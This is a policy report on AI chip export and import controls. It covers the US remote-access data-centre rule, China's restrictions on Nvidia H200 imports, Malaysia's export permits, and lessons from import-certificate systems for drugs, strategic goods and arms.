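Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a physical or digital network. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find it unclear whether operators must also add up the capacity they provide to separate restricted customers. If they don't have to, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies without a licence under this provision. A Chinese company might also rent 700 from each of three unconnected operators. It could use those chips to serve a model to the public, though training one large model across three separate sites would be harder.

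### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders 1,000 H200s from a server builder in Taiwan. They will be the only AI chips in the cloud company's data centre, and one prospective tenant is the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer.

The server builder must first consider the destination. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. About 40 countries were already subject to such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement, with a list of approved companies. Katten expect BIS to take into account how well Malaysia controls exports and how far it cooperates with the United States.

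If the cloud company belonged to an American group, the server builder would not need this licence but would have to report each transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. If the data centre were in Germany, the builder would not need a licence for the destination or have to file a monthly report.

Next come the tenants. The server builder asks the cloud company how it screens its customers and who owns them, and learns about the Singaporean subsidiary. Whether the sale needs a licence on this ground depends on how many chips the subsidiary will rent:

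- With 800 chips, it would have access to 12.7 million TPP. That is over the threshold, so the server builder needs a licence.
- With 600 chips, it would have only 9.5 million TPP, but also 60% of the data centre's capacity. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule on supplying chips "for an entity" covers any data centre where a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. On that reading the server builder still needs a licence.
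- With 400 chips, the subsidiary would be under both limits, at 6.3 million TPP and 40%.

BIS's new data-centre control makes no exception for operators headquartered in the United States, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). However, the threshold does not apply if the tenant uses the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", such as one that ranks products in an online shop, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates any new text, images or software does not qualify. The exception is uncertain for existing data centres, because Katten found a passage in the preamble under which they could serve recommender systems for 90 days and would then need a licence.

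Suppose the subsidiary takes 400 chips and BIS grants the licence for Malaysia. A year later, the subsidiary asks for another 400. The cloud company must get its own licence from BIS before it agrees, even though it already owns the chips and they will stay where they are. If it agrees without a licence, it breaks US law, and so does its Taiwanese supplier if the supplier knowingly sends more hardware for the same use.

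If the cloud company had already been renting 800 chips to the subsidiary before the rule appeared, it would instead have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Applying in time is not enough, and Legal 500 points out that BIS has not explained what happens to a company still waiting for an answer on that date. Hardware already on its way on 19 November 2026 could travel under the old rules if it arrived within 30 days.

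### Where the checks stop

The new checks depend on an honest supplier questioning an operator who needs its chips. A data centre that buys from smugglers won't get a questionnaire. A front company can also give false answers, most easily by claiming to have no tenants. The Southeast Asian firm in the Super Micro case allegedly told its supplier that the servers were for its own use. Such a firm would have nothing to declare under the threshold, although the licence for the destination would let BIS ask whether it had a building for the servers.

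Data centres inside the United States are another gap. National Law Review notes that the new rule does not apply to chips installed there, because it governs exports and transfers abroad and these chips have never left the country. A Chinese company could rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule, although the same contract in Johor would require a licence.

BIS can do little on its own about buyers who lie in countries where the government allows it, so it has threatened those countries too. In the rule's summary, BIS announces that the Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. This gives Malaysia or Thailand a reason to police its own buyers, but it provides no law for doing so, and the rule does not require either country to pass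 one.

### Doubts about BIS's authority

The legal basis of the new rule is uncertain, at least for the parts that apply to data centres after they receive their chips. According to WilmerHale, BIS used to advise that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over cloud access, but Congress has not passed it. Critics can fairly ask why BIS wanted a new law if it already had that authority.

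BIS answers that it still regulates the chips. The EAR already allow BIS to control what people use exported goods for, and BIS classes a change of use as a transfer. That argument seems fairly strong for the supplier, who is exporting something, but it is weaker for an operator whose chips stay in the same racks under the same owner. WilmerHale add that the text does not identify which prohibition an existing data centre would break by carrying on after the 90 days. The only consequence the text states is a loss of future supplies.

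BIS's claim about the past is even more contentious. It says the 2023 rule always required operators to have a licence if they built data centres mainly for Chinese tenants. Morrison Foerster call such claims contestable, and National Law Review's lawyers are sarcastic about a prohibition that nobody had noticed. BIS wants companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Katten advise clients to speak to a lawyer before doing so, since they would be admitting to an offence that a court might later decide did not exist.

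BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale read this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. If the agencies do disagree, buyers can't be sure how eagerly BIS will enforce the rule.

In the meantime, private contracts are likely to spread the duties further than BIS could alone. Katten suggest that data centres forbid resale to restricted companies, reserve the right to audit tenants and keep a running count of the TPP each group of customers uses. They also advise lenders to examine export-control risks before financing a data centre, and to treat a breach as a default on the loan. An operator might take a bank's threat to call in a loan more seriously than a fine from a foreign agency.

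### Nvidia's own conditions

Nvidia can impose conditions that go beyond the law, because every company that wants its chips needs its goodwill. It keeps a list of approved customers, and according to press reports in July 2026 it removed more than half of those in Asia. In November 2026 the press reported that Nvidia had set a revenue limit on Chinese business. The removals came months before the remote-access rule, so the rule's presumption can't have caused them. But the presumption gives Nvidia another reason to be strict, since it could now be liable for a customer that won't answer questions.

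Nvidia can act more quickly through a private list than BIS can through a public rule, because BIS needs specific facts before it can put a company on the Entity List, whereas Nvidia can stop selling to a customer on suspicion alone. The customer has no right to a hearing, and an honest cloud company can lose its supply because it is new or because of its neighbours. Nvidia also gives up revenue each time it removes a buyer, so it might relax the conditions when political pressure fades.

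Removing a buyer from the list may not stop it from getting chips either. A company that can no longer buy openly may turn to resellers, who ask fewer questions and have a stronger incentive to accept the answers.

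## What happened when countries restricted imports of AI chips?

In 2026 China kept most of the H200 chips that Nvidia had built for Chinese customers out of the mainland. It required approval for purchases and stopped unapproved chips at customs, so it didn't need inspectors in data centres. China is the main example of a government restricting imports of AI chips, but its case is unusual because the United States had agreed to their sale. The United States and Malaysia also have rules for AI chips that cross their borders, but the American rule is a tax and Malaysia's applies to chips leaving the country.

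### How China blocked the H20 and the H200

China first restricted the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for the Chinese market. From about August 2025, soon after the US let sales resume, Beijing in effect blocked them, more through pressure than through published rules. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes how officials summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip, state media campaigned against it, and the government barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of China's AI chip market had shrunk to zero.

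The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, so Chinese companies would give up more by refusing it than they did by refusing the H20. By December 2025 they had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. In January 2026, the same week the US government formally opened the way for these sales, China's customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter the country. On 13 January, Chinese officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. A source quoted in *China's customs agents are told Nvidia's H200 chips not permitted*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, called the wording "so severe that it is basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons and did not say how long the measure would last.

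Over the next few months Beijing seemed to relent more than once, but few chips reached China. Reuters reported in late January that China had agreed to let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy a total of more than 400,000 H200s. Nvidia, which had stopped making the chip because of the effective ban, restarted production in March after reports of a further approval, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*. By May the US had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reports that they held back from buying after guidance from the Chinese government. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached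 mainland China and Hong Kong.

The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips. By then the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, had to approve every purchase. Regulators also told companies that they could use H200s in Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border. That permission was of little use because Hong Kong's data centres have limited power capacity. An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 500,000 chips would need about 625 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Hong Kong's 47 data centres have about 581 megawatts in total.

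By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the preceding months. In H100-equivalents, the stockpile was nearly as large as Epoch's central estimate of all AI chips smuggled into China through 2025.

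### How much of this was Beijing's doing?

The US government also limited the supply. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Nvidia and AMD asked BIS for permission to export 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved nearly 880,000. Their figures come from licensing data up to May 2026, which a committee of the US House of Representatives published in November. Alibaba wanted about 950,000 chips, and BIS approved 75,000. So even if China had allowed every import, its companies would not have received most of the chips they wanted.

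China then set a lower limit of its own. The technology publication The Information reported in July that officials had offered companies permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, and that total approvals might be under 200,000. The figures for each stage vary in quality:

| Stage | Chips | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD applied to export | 3.4 million | US licensing data |
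| BIS approved by May 2026 | Nearly 880,000 | US licensing data |
| China might approve in total | Fewer than 200,000 | The Information |
| In storage in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 | Two unnamed people |
| Reached the mainland by early November | About 10,000 for each of several companies | One unnamed person |

The first two rows include AMD's chips and the others cover only the H200, so one can't simply subtract one row from another. Only the last two rows show the effect of the import control, and they rely on three or fewer unnamed Reuters sources. China's planning agency and industry ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions.

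Nvidia's accounts show that in the quarter to 25 October 2026 it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) warns that the total isn't only for H200s, so the real number may be different. Still, the estimate fits an account in which several companies got 10,000 chips each and some others took chips to Hong Kong. In the previous quarter, sales to China were less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Together with Kessler's testimony, these figures are fairly good evidence that few chips got through legally.

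The accounts also suggest that the Hong Kong stockpile was mostly unsold. At the same price, 600,000 chips would be worth $16.2 billion, far more than Nvidia reported in sales to China. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, mainly for Chinese customers, and these may be largely the same chips. If so, the NDRC stopped most of the purchases before buyers had paid for the chips and before the chips reached Chinese customs.

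On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused delivery even before then. But the halt ended the test of China's import restrictions, because if few H200s enter China from now on, Nvidia's decision will be enough to explain it.

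### Why China could do without inspectors

Beijing could restrict imports easily because a handful of companies wanted most of the chips, and the government knew who they were and could call their managers to a meeting. These companies need official goodwill for much more than chips, so a firm that ignored the guidance would have risked a lot for one shipment. Each sale also involved a lot of paperwork, including a BIS license to sell to a known customer and a laboratory test of the chips, so an official could block it by withholding a signature.

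Other governments could copy this for their own large buyers. If Malaysia or Thailand required data centres to meet security conditions before receiving chips, it would be dealing with companies that could lose buildings, power contracts and permits, which a shell company with a rented office doesn't have. China's experience is therefore better evidence about unsafe transfers to large operators than about smuggling through fronts.

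China's motives also make the case hard to generalise from. Officials gave no reasons in January, and Reuters' sources could not tell whether Beijing wanted to help domestic chipmakers, was undecided or was seeking leverage in talks with Washington. Later reports mostly point to industrial policy. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model) and save the H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weaker. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites analysts who think Beijing let some chips in to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. A government that blocks imports at another country's request may put less effort into the policy than one protecting its own industry, and even China relaxed its control when its leading developers needed the chips.

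Officials can announce an unwritten rule quickly and loosen it for one company without changing the law, but it is hard for everyone else to plan around. Nvidia stopped and restarted a production line, and Lenovo told customers in August that they could order H200 servers again, though each order still needed the NDRC's approval. Import controls meant to get foreign suppliers and honest buyers to cooperate would need published conditions, so that companies could know in advance whether they met them.

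### Leakage, prices and other routes

Some H200s got into China without approval. Three people told Reuters that intermediaries had shipped small quantities by indirect routes, but they did not say how many. At the end of October, a seller in mainland China offered an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000), about three times the price a year earlier. Eight H200s would cost $216,000 at the reported price for licensed sales. The server includes other parts, but the difference still leaves room for a large profit for anyone who can get one into China.

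The price is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from one unnamed person and was an offer that may not have led to a sale. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports a university procurement result from 21 October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. Eight cards at that price would cost about 3.5 million yuan, well below the offer for the server, though single cards and complete servers aren't directly comparable. The university may have bought them lawfully, since officials had discussed in January whether to exempt academic research.

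If the price did triple, the import block probably contributed. A year earlier, the US still banned H200 sales to China, so the older price was already for smuggled chips. Prices should have fallen once Washington allowed legal sales, but they rose, which suggests that the chips Beijing let in did little to satisfy demand. Demand for computing power was also growing quickly, and American prosecutors were making smuggling riskier, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from the block.

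The block also left Chinese developers with other sources of computing power. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access to foreign data centres provided 24% of China's AI computing resources and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US does not license for China, were offered in China for more than 20 million yuan each.

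Buyers could also switch to a different product. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with US export rules. The cards' combined list price was over $35 billion, about 15 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper chips in China in its latest quarter. The companies may have had several reasons for the order, but a control that names one chip encourages buyers to switch to another.

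It is hard to find any effect on the AI models themselves. Goel reports in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that in July 2026, before the first large H200 deliveries, the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model called K3 that nearly matched the most advanced American ones. A country can therefore turn away several hundred thousand legal chips while its leading companies go on training strong models with chips they already have, rent or smuggle. Chinese developers might still have done better with more chips.

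### The American tariff

The United States has charged a 25% tariff on some advanced AI chips since 15 January 2026, mainly to take a share of the revenue from sales to China. When President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, he said that 25% of the revenue would go to the government. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government taxes the chips as imports. The chips go from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, where Nvidia pays the tariff, and then to China.

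According to Mondaq (2026), the tariff covers chips in two narrow performance ranges. The first is a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200. The second is a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second, which includes AMD's MI325X. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but lower memory bandwidth, so the tariff does not cover it.

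Most American buyers don't pay, because the government exempts chips for US data centres, repairs, research, startups, the public sector, and consumer and industrial uses outside data centres. A US data centre qualifies only if it has more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, so a smaller one would need another exemption. The chips that aren't exempt are mostly on their way to customers abroad.

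If Nvidia paid the tariff on the full value of the $2.4 billion of Hopper products it sold to China in the quarter to October, the US government received about $600 million. This revenue is weak evidence about whether tariffs can limit the trade, because the US designed this tariff to profit from sales it had already licensed. The tariff may still have limited those sales unintentionally. Engadget reports that the Chinese government worried about hidden vulnerabilities in H200s, partly because the chips had to pass through US territory.

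The exemptions are more relevant to buyer-side controls than the tax is. They depend on what the chips are for, and an importer claims one by declaring the goods under a specific tariff code. US customs therefore already asks importers of some AI chips to declare an end use at the border. An importer that lies is lying to the government of the country where the chips will be, which can check on them later. Importers also have a financial incentive to make the declaration, since honestly declaring an exempt use saves them a quarter of the chips' value.

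### Malaysia's permit for chips that leave

Malaysia controls AI chips when they leave the country rather than when they enter. Since 14 July 2025, anyone who exports high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, has needed a permit from the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI).

MITI introduced the permit quickly by using an existing law. The Strategic Trade Act of 2010 controls goods on a list, and AI chips were not on it. But section 12 of the act is a catch-all that requires people to notify the authorities at least 30 days before they move unlisted goods that they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect someone will misuse. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) relies on this section while the ministry considers adding the chips to the list. Under the announcement, all such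 exports need a permit, but section 12 applies only to known or suspected misuse. An exporter who claims to have suspected nothing might therefore challenge the requirement in court.

Companies still don't need a licence to bring AI chips into Malaysia, and data centres don't have to tell the government who their end users are, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The consequences became obvious in November 2026, when the scandal over Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, reached its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, which had brought its own servers into rented data centres. Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, began to check with customs whether any of the chips had left the country and, if so, whether legally. The ministry's statement announced no finding of wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed,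 checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

The minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had seen no documents showing re-exports and wanted to see the shipping manifests before accusing anyone. But a manifest shows only what the exporter declared, and a smuggler who labels servers as something else will not apply for a permit. On 1 December, Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the United States for a list of buyers so that officials could keep a register and see whether equipment later went elsewhere.

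An export permit works much better when officials also have a record of imports. Suppose a company brings 1,000 chips into Johor and smuggles out 400. If it had to register the chips on arrival, an official could ask to see all 1,000, find only 600, and require the company to explain the difference. With only an export permit, the official doesn't know how many chips arrived and must catch the 400 as they leave. Malaysia's customs service does receive import declarations, but these probably didn't identify AI chips and their owners clearly, since Johari needed to ask Washington.

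Malaysia might get some of the missing numbers from Singapore, which is investigating whether servers shipped through it to Malaysia went somewhere else, contrary to what companies had declared in Singapore. Malaysian officials could use those declarations to work out what should have arrived by that route, but not what came directly from Taiwan or the United States.

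## How well have government import certificates worked for drugs, arms and strategic goods?

Government import certificates have worked well for medical drugs, but less well for strategic goods and weapons. They deal with the problem Malaysia has with AI chips, whose buyers its trade minister could not name. Before the goods leave the exporting country, the importing government gives the buyer a document that approves the purchase. The exporting government checks the document and only then lets the goods go. In some systems the importing government also confirms later that they arrived. (The Kimberley Process for rough diamonds works the other way round, with a certificate from the exporting government.)

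Neither government has to send inspectors to the other's territory, but the exporting government relies on the importing one to know its buyers and care what they do with the goods.

### Medical narcotics

Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, each government estimates how much of each narcotic drug, such as morphine, its country will need in the coming year. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a body of 13 experts, must confirm the estimate. By November 2024, 167 countries and territories had sent the Board estimates for 2025. The Board writes estimates for those that can't, and 33 relied on its estimates in 2024. According to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026), the system works because it also covers countries that never joined the convention.

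The estimates limit what a country may import. The amount of a drug it makes and imports in a year may not exceed the total it uses in medicine and science, uses to make other products, exports, adds to its approved stock and acquires for approved special purposes. For example, a country that has no drug factories, uses 100 kilograms of morphine, exports 20 and may add 10 to its stock can import up to 130 kilograms. Exporting countries must also keep their shipments to a country within its estimates, plus whatever it will re-export.

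Each consignment then needs two permits. The importer gets an authorisation from its own government and passes it to the exporter. The exporter's government must verify that the document is genuine before it issues an export authorisation. If officials have doubts, they can ask the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB). Over five years, INCB helped governments check papers and transactions for psychotropic substances, such as sedatives and stimulants, in 73 cases. Governments can also exchange the permits electronically, which makes forgery harder.

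Both governments later report what they traded, and the Board compares the reports. In 2024 it asked 32 countries about mismatches in their narcotics trade for 2023, and 21 had replied by November. They mostly gave clerical causes, such as listing a transit country as the trading partner. The Board also asked 18 countries about possible excess imports or exports, but only six had answered. It pursues these questions with governments rather than by searching warehouses, so the system doesn't depend on a central inspectorate.

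The results for drugs look very good. The UN Information Service describes the diversion of legally produced drugs as very low, and in 2008 INCB called diversions of narcotic drugs "virtually non-existent". However, INCB is not a neutral judge because it supervises the system, and it relies heavily on governments to report their own failures. The best results also apply only to international trade. INCB has acknowledged that drugs still leak from legal channels inside countries after import.

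Psychotropic substances provide stronger evidence, because many of them were traded for years without certificates. A 1971 convention required import and export authorisations for the most tightly controlled substances, but not for those in Schedules III and IV. Traffickers widely diverted these from legal trade in the 1970s and 1980s. From 1985 the UN's Economic and Social Council asked governments to extend the authorisations to both schedules, and all the major trading countries have now done so. In its report for 2024, INCB said it knew of only one case of diversion from international trade in recent years. Other things also changed, including a large fall in barbiturate prescriptions, but the certificates probably contributed considerably to the improvement.

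The records behind this success are untidy. In 310 cases in 2023, across 101 countries and territories, governments let in more of a psychotropic substance than their own assessments of need allowed. The Board also asked 114 governments about 745 mismatches in the trade data for 2022, and 65 of those governments replied. Most of the mismatches may be clerical errors, as with narcotics, but the Board can't know this for the 49 governments that did not answer.

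Diversion may also be low partly because traffickers have other sources of supply. They can get heroin made from illegal opium, or fentanyl from an illegal laboratory, so they have less reason to forge papers for a shipment of hospital morphine.

The estimates can also harm patients if officials set them too low. Poorer countries use much less morphine than North America and Europe, although the world has enough raw material. INCB (2026) thinks one reason may be that some governments' estimates don't reflect their countries' medical needs. An outdated estimate can delay imports of drugs that patients need, and traffickers can exploit an inflated one. As of late 2024, 64 governments had not fully revised their assessments for psychotropic substances in at least three years.

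Still, officials can estimate medical need from patients and prescriptions, and that need changes fairly slowly, so gross fraud is easy to spot. The UN Information Service's *Tracking Traffickers* gives the example of several tons of sleeping pills on their way to a country that needs a few kilograms.

### Chemicals for making drugs

Governments have had more trouble with precursors, the chemicals from which criminals make drugs. Many of these chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, and criminals can often replace one with another.

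Under a 1988 UN convention, an importing government can require notice before any controlled drug precursor is shipped to it, and 121 governments had done so by November 2024. The exporting government enters the planned shipment in PEN Online, a website the International Narcotics Control Board has run since 2006. The importing government can then check whether the buyer exists and plausibly needs that much of the chemical. In March 2025, the system helped governments stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor, enough to make 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl. The chemical had come under international control only three months earlier.

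A notice is weaker than a certificate because it doesn't require the importing government to approve anything. Morphine can't be shipped until the importing country issues a permit, but a precursor shipment may go ahead even if officials there ignore the notice. Governments have sent about 500,000 notices, and importing governments have viewed 85% of them, according to INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), which leaves roughly 75,000 unopened.

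Some countries have no office to handle the notices. In its report on precursors for 2024, INCB lists 13 countries that had not told it which authority, if any, was responsible for precursor controls. Other countries have three or more authorities with overlapping duties. The Board considers both situations useful to traffickers.

But the larger problem is that traffickers substitute uncontrolled chemicals for controlled ones. In the year to November 2024, governments used another of the Board's platforms to report more than 500 new incidents involving precursors or equipment. The incidents involved 147 substances, only 18 of which were under international control. This suggests that traffickers can easily find something that isn't on the list, although a count of substances doesn't show that most precursors by weight are uncontrolled. Some traffickers use "designer" precursors, which chemists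 create to get around the controls and which have no known legitimate use.

Governments have responded by controlling groups of related chemicals together. China, for example, controls all the esters (a type of chemical derivative) of three acids used to make amphetamines and ecstasy, whereas the international list covers only some. The Board also runs a voluntary version of PEN Online for chemicals that are not on the international list. By July 2025 it had active users in 80 countries and territories, but they had sent only 2,400 notices since 2022, compared with at least 30,000 a year through the main system.

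Customs officers also need to recognise the goods. The Board asks the World Customs Organization, which maintains the international system of tariff codes, to give each newly controlled chemical its own code. The chemicals added in 2024 will not get their codes until the 2028 edition. Until then, a country's trade statistics will lump each chemical together with others unless the country creates its own temporary code.

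### Strategic goods in the Cold War

The Western allies used import certificates to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and coordinated their export controls through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe COCOM as an informal organisation without a treaty, whose members were Japan and all the NATO countries except Iceland.

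COCOM's members adopted the import certificate and delivery verification system in early 1951. If a French company wanted to buy an American machine tool, it would promise its own government not to re-export the machine without permission, and the French government would certify the promise in an import certificate. The American exporter would submit the certificate with its export licence application. When the machine arrived, French customs could issue a delivery verification, which the French company would send to the exporter, who would pass it to the American licensing office.

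These papers passed through traders' hands, so dishonest traders could forge them. The allied governments therefore began sending copies of the certificates directly to each other. An internal American review, the CFEP Drafting Group's *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (1955), concluded that this and other improvements had largely ended forgery. The group did not count forgeries before and after the changes, but it was frank about other failures, which makes its judgement easier to trust.

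The certificates failed to stop large quantities of goods from getting through, at least at first. The group cites a study which found that about 80,000 tons of embargoed copper reached the Soviet bloc in 1951. That was the certificates' first year, so the figure doesn't show how well the system worked once it was running properly. Copper was also hard to control because countries outside COCOM, such as Chile, exported it, and experienced traders specialised in getting such goods to the East.

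Import certificates also did not cover goods that a trader sent through a member's port without importing them there. Until January 1955, COCOM had no common basis for stopping embargoed goods that passed through a member's territory on their way to the bloc. Its members then began to require a separate transit certificate from the country where the goods originated, though several soon interpreted the new rule more narrowly than the Americans had expected.

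The allies also embargoed more goods for China than for the Soviet bloc in Europe, so a trader could lawfully sell some goods to Eastern Europe and have them sent on to China. The certificates did not cover many of these goods. The drafting group thought this was its most serious enforcement problem, and known diversions by this route were significant. AI chips pose much the same problem, because a chip that a company may lawfully buy in one country is forbidden in another.

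Some importing governments also lacked the will or the means to enforce the buyer's promise. The drafting group complained of understaffed agencies, weak laws, and economic ministries that cared more about promoting trade than controlling it. COCOM's members never agreed on a general list of suspect companies. Buyers' promises could be even less reliable outside COCOM. British officials told the National Academies that East European guarantees against diversion were suspect at best and more likely worthless, so verification schemes would be of little use.

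The certificates also limited quantities less strictly than narcotics permits did. In a memorandum to COCOM, the United States Delegation reported accepting certificates that were valid for six months and covered unlimited amounts. The Americans didn't think this endangered the controls, and delivery verifications still recorded what arrived. But without a limit, an official could not tell from the certificate whether a buyer had ordered too much.

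### Why the United States dropped the certificates

The United States stopped requiring import certificates for dual-use exports in March 2015. COCOM had dissolved in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement later replaced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security had argued in *Proposed Revisions to the Support Document Requirements of the Export Administration Regulations* (2014) that the system had become a burden with little benefit.

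Import certificates burdened American exporters partly because the paperwork had to be mailed. The exporter asked the foreign buyer for a certificate, the buyer applied to its government, the government processed and returned the form, and the buyer mailed the signed original to the United States. Many other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement did not require certificates for dual-use goods, so American exporters faced a delay that some of their competitors didn't.

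BIS also objected that an import certificate included no statement by the end user about the actual use of the goods. A delivery verification showed that the goods had arrived, but BIS considered it less reliable than a check on the buyer before a licence was issued or a visit after delivery.

Most commenters welcomed the change, but one defended the certificates. It argued that some companies could get them quickly, and that a certificate told the importing government about sensitive goods and committed it to take responsibility for later exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Revisions to Support Document Requirements for License Applications* (2015) that the certificate only notified the government of a planned import, and that the exporter remained responsible for any later export.

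These are better arguments against a particular form than against the two-government method. Governments could send certificates electronically, as they now can for narcotics, and could require the buyer to name the end user and the use. BIS kept an end-user statement issued by the Chinese government for certain exports to China, so it apparently still saw some value in a foreign government's document for the destination that worried it more. The reply about responsibility is harder to answer, since a certificate is little use if the government that signs it doesn't intend to follow the goods.

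Import certificates are still in use elsewhere. The United States validates them for its own importers when a foreign supplier needs one, under a provision in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748*. Singapore has issued import certificates and delivery verifications since 1955. Singapore Customs' *Import and Export of Goods Covered under Import Certificate and Delivery Verification* describes them as an assurance to the exporting country, available whether or not Singapore's own strategic-goods law controls the item. Singapore could therefore probably certify a shipment of AI servers under its existing procedure if the exporting country asked it to.

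### End-user certificates for arms

Arms exporters generally ask for an end-user certificate that restricts resale. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, supports this practice but doesn't require importing states to certify every purchase. They must give exporting states relevant information on request, which may include end-user documents, and must be able to regulate arms imports where necessary. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

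The US State Department requires a "Nontransfer and Use Certificate" for significant military equipment. It may also require an import certificate and delivery verification when an American company exports defence articles to a private buyer in a participating country, according to FindLaw.

Forgers have exploited officials' unfamiliarity with other countries' stamps. In 2001 a UN panel investigating breaches of the arms embargo on Liberia found that brokers had used certificates forged in the name of neighbouring Guinea. Direct contact between the exporting government and Guinea's could have exposed these forgeries, as such contact did with forged COCOM certificates.

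Checking with the issuing government helps much less when the certificate is genuine but the government is dishonest. The same panel found that Robert Guéï, the military ruler of Côte d'Ivoire, had signed a certificate for ammunition, some of which went on to Liberia. His office would presumably have confirmed the certificate if the exporting government had asked.

A promise can also fail years after delivery. Swiss hand grenades sold to the United Arab Emirates in 2003 and 2004 turned up in Syria in 2012, although the Emirates had promised not to re-export them. Switzerland then began requiring some buyers to accept visits after delivery. A visit can establish whether the weapons are still where they should be, which a certificate can't, but it needs the buyer's consent. It may also come too late for the exporting state to recover anything, leaving it mainly with the power to refuse the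 buyer's next order.

Exporting states also relax their own requirements under commercial pressure. In April 2024 BIS tightened its rules for firearms exports, requiring most applicants to upload the buyer's import permit. In September 2025 it rescinded nearly all of these changes, citing manufacturers' estimates that the restrictions would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year in sales. The estimates covered all the restrictions, so they don't show what the permit requirement alone would have cost. BIS can still ask for permits case by case, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Biden Era Firearms Export Rule*.

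### Would certificates work for AI chips?

AI chips have fewer lawful makers than drugs or copper, so they better meet one condition for import certificates to work. If Taiwan and the United States released advanced chips only to buyers with a certificate, most honest buyers would have to get one. Governments would also have to require a new certificate for each resale abroad. Otherwise, a distributor could import chips properly and then sell them to anyone.

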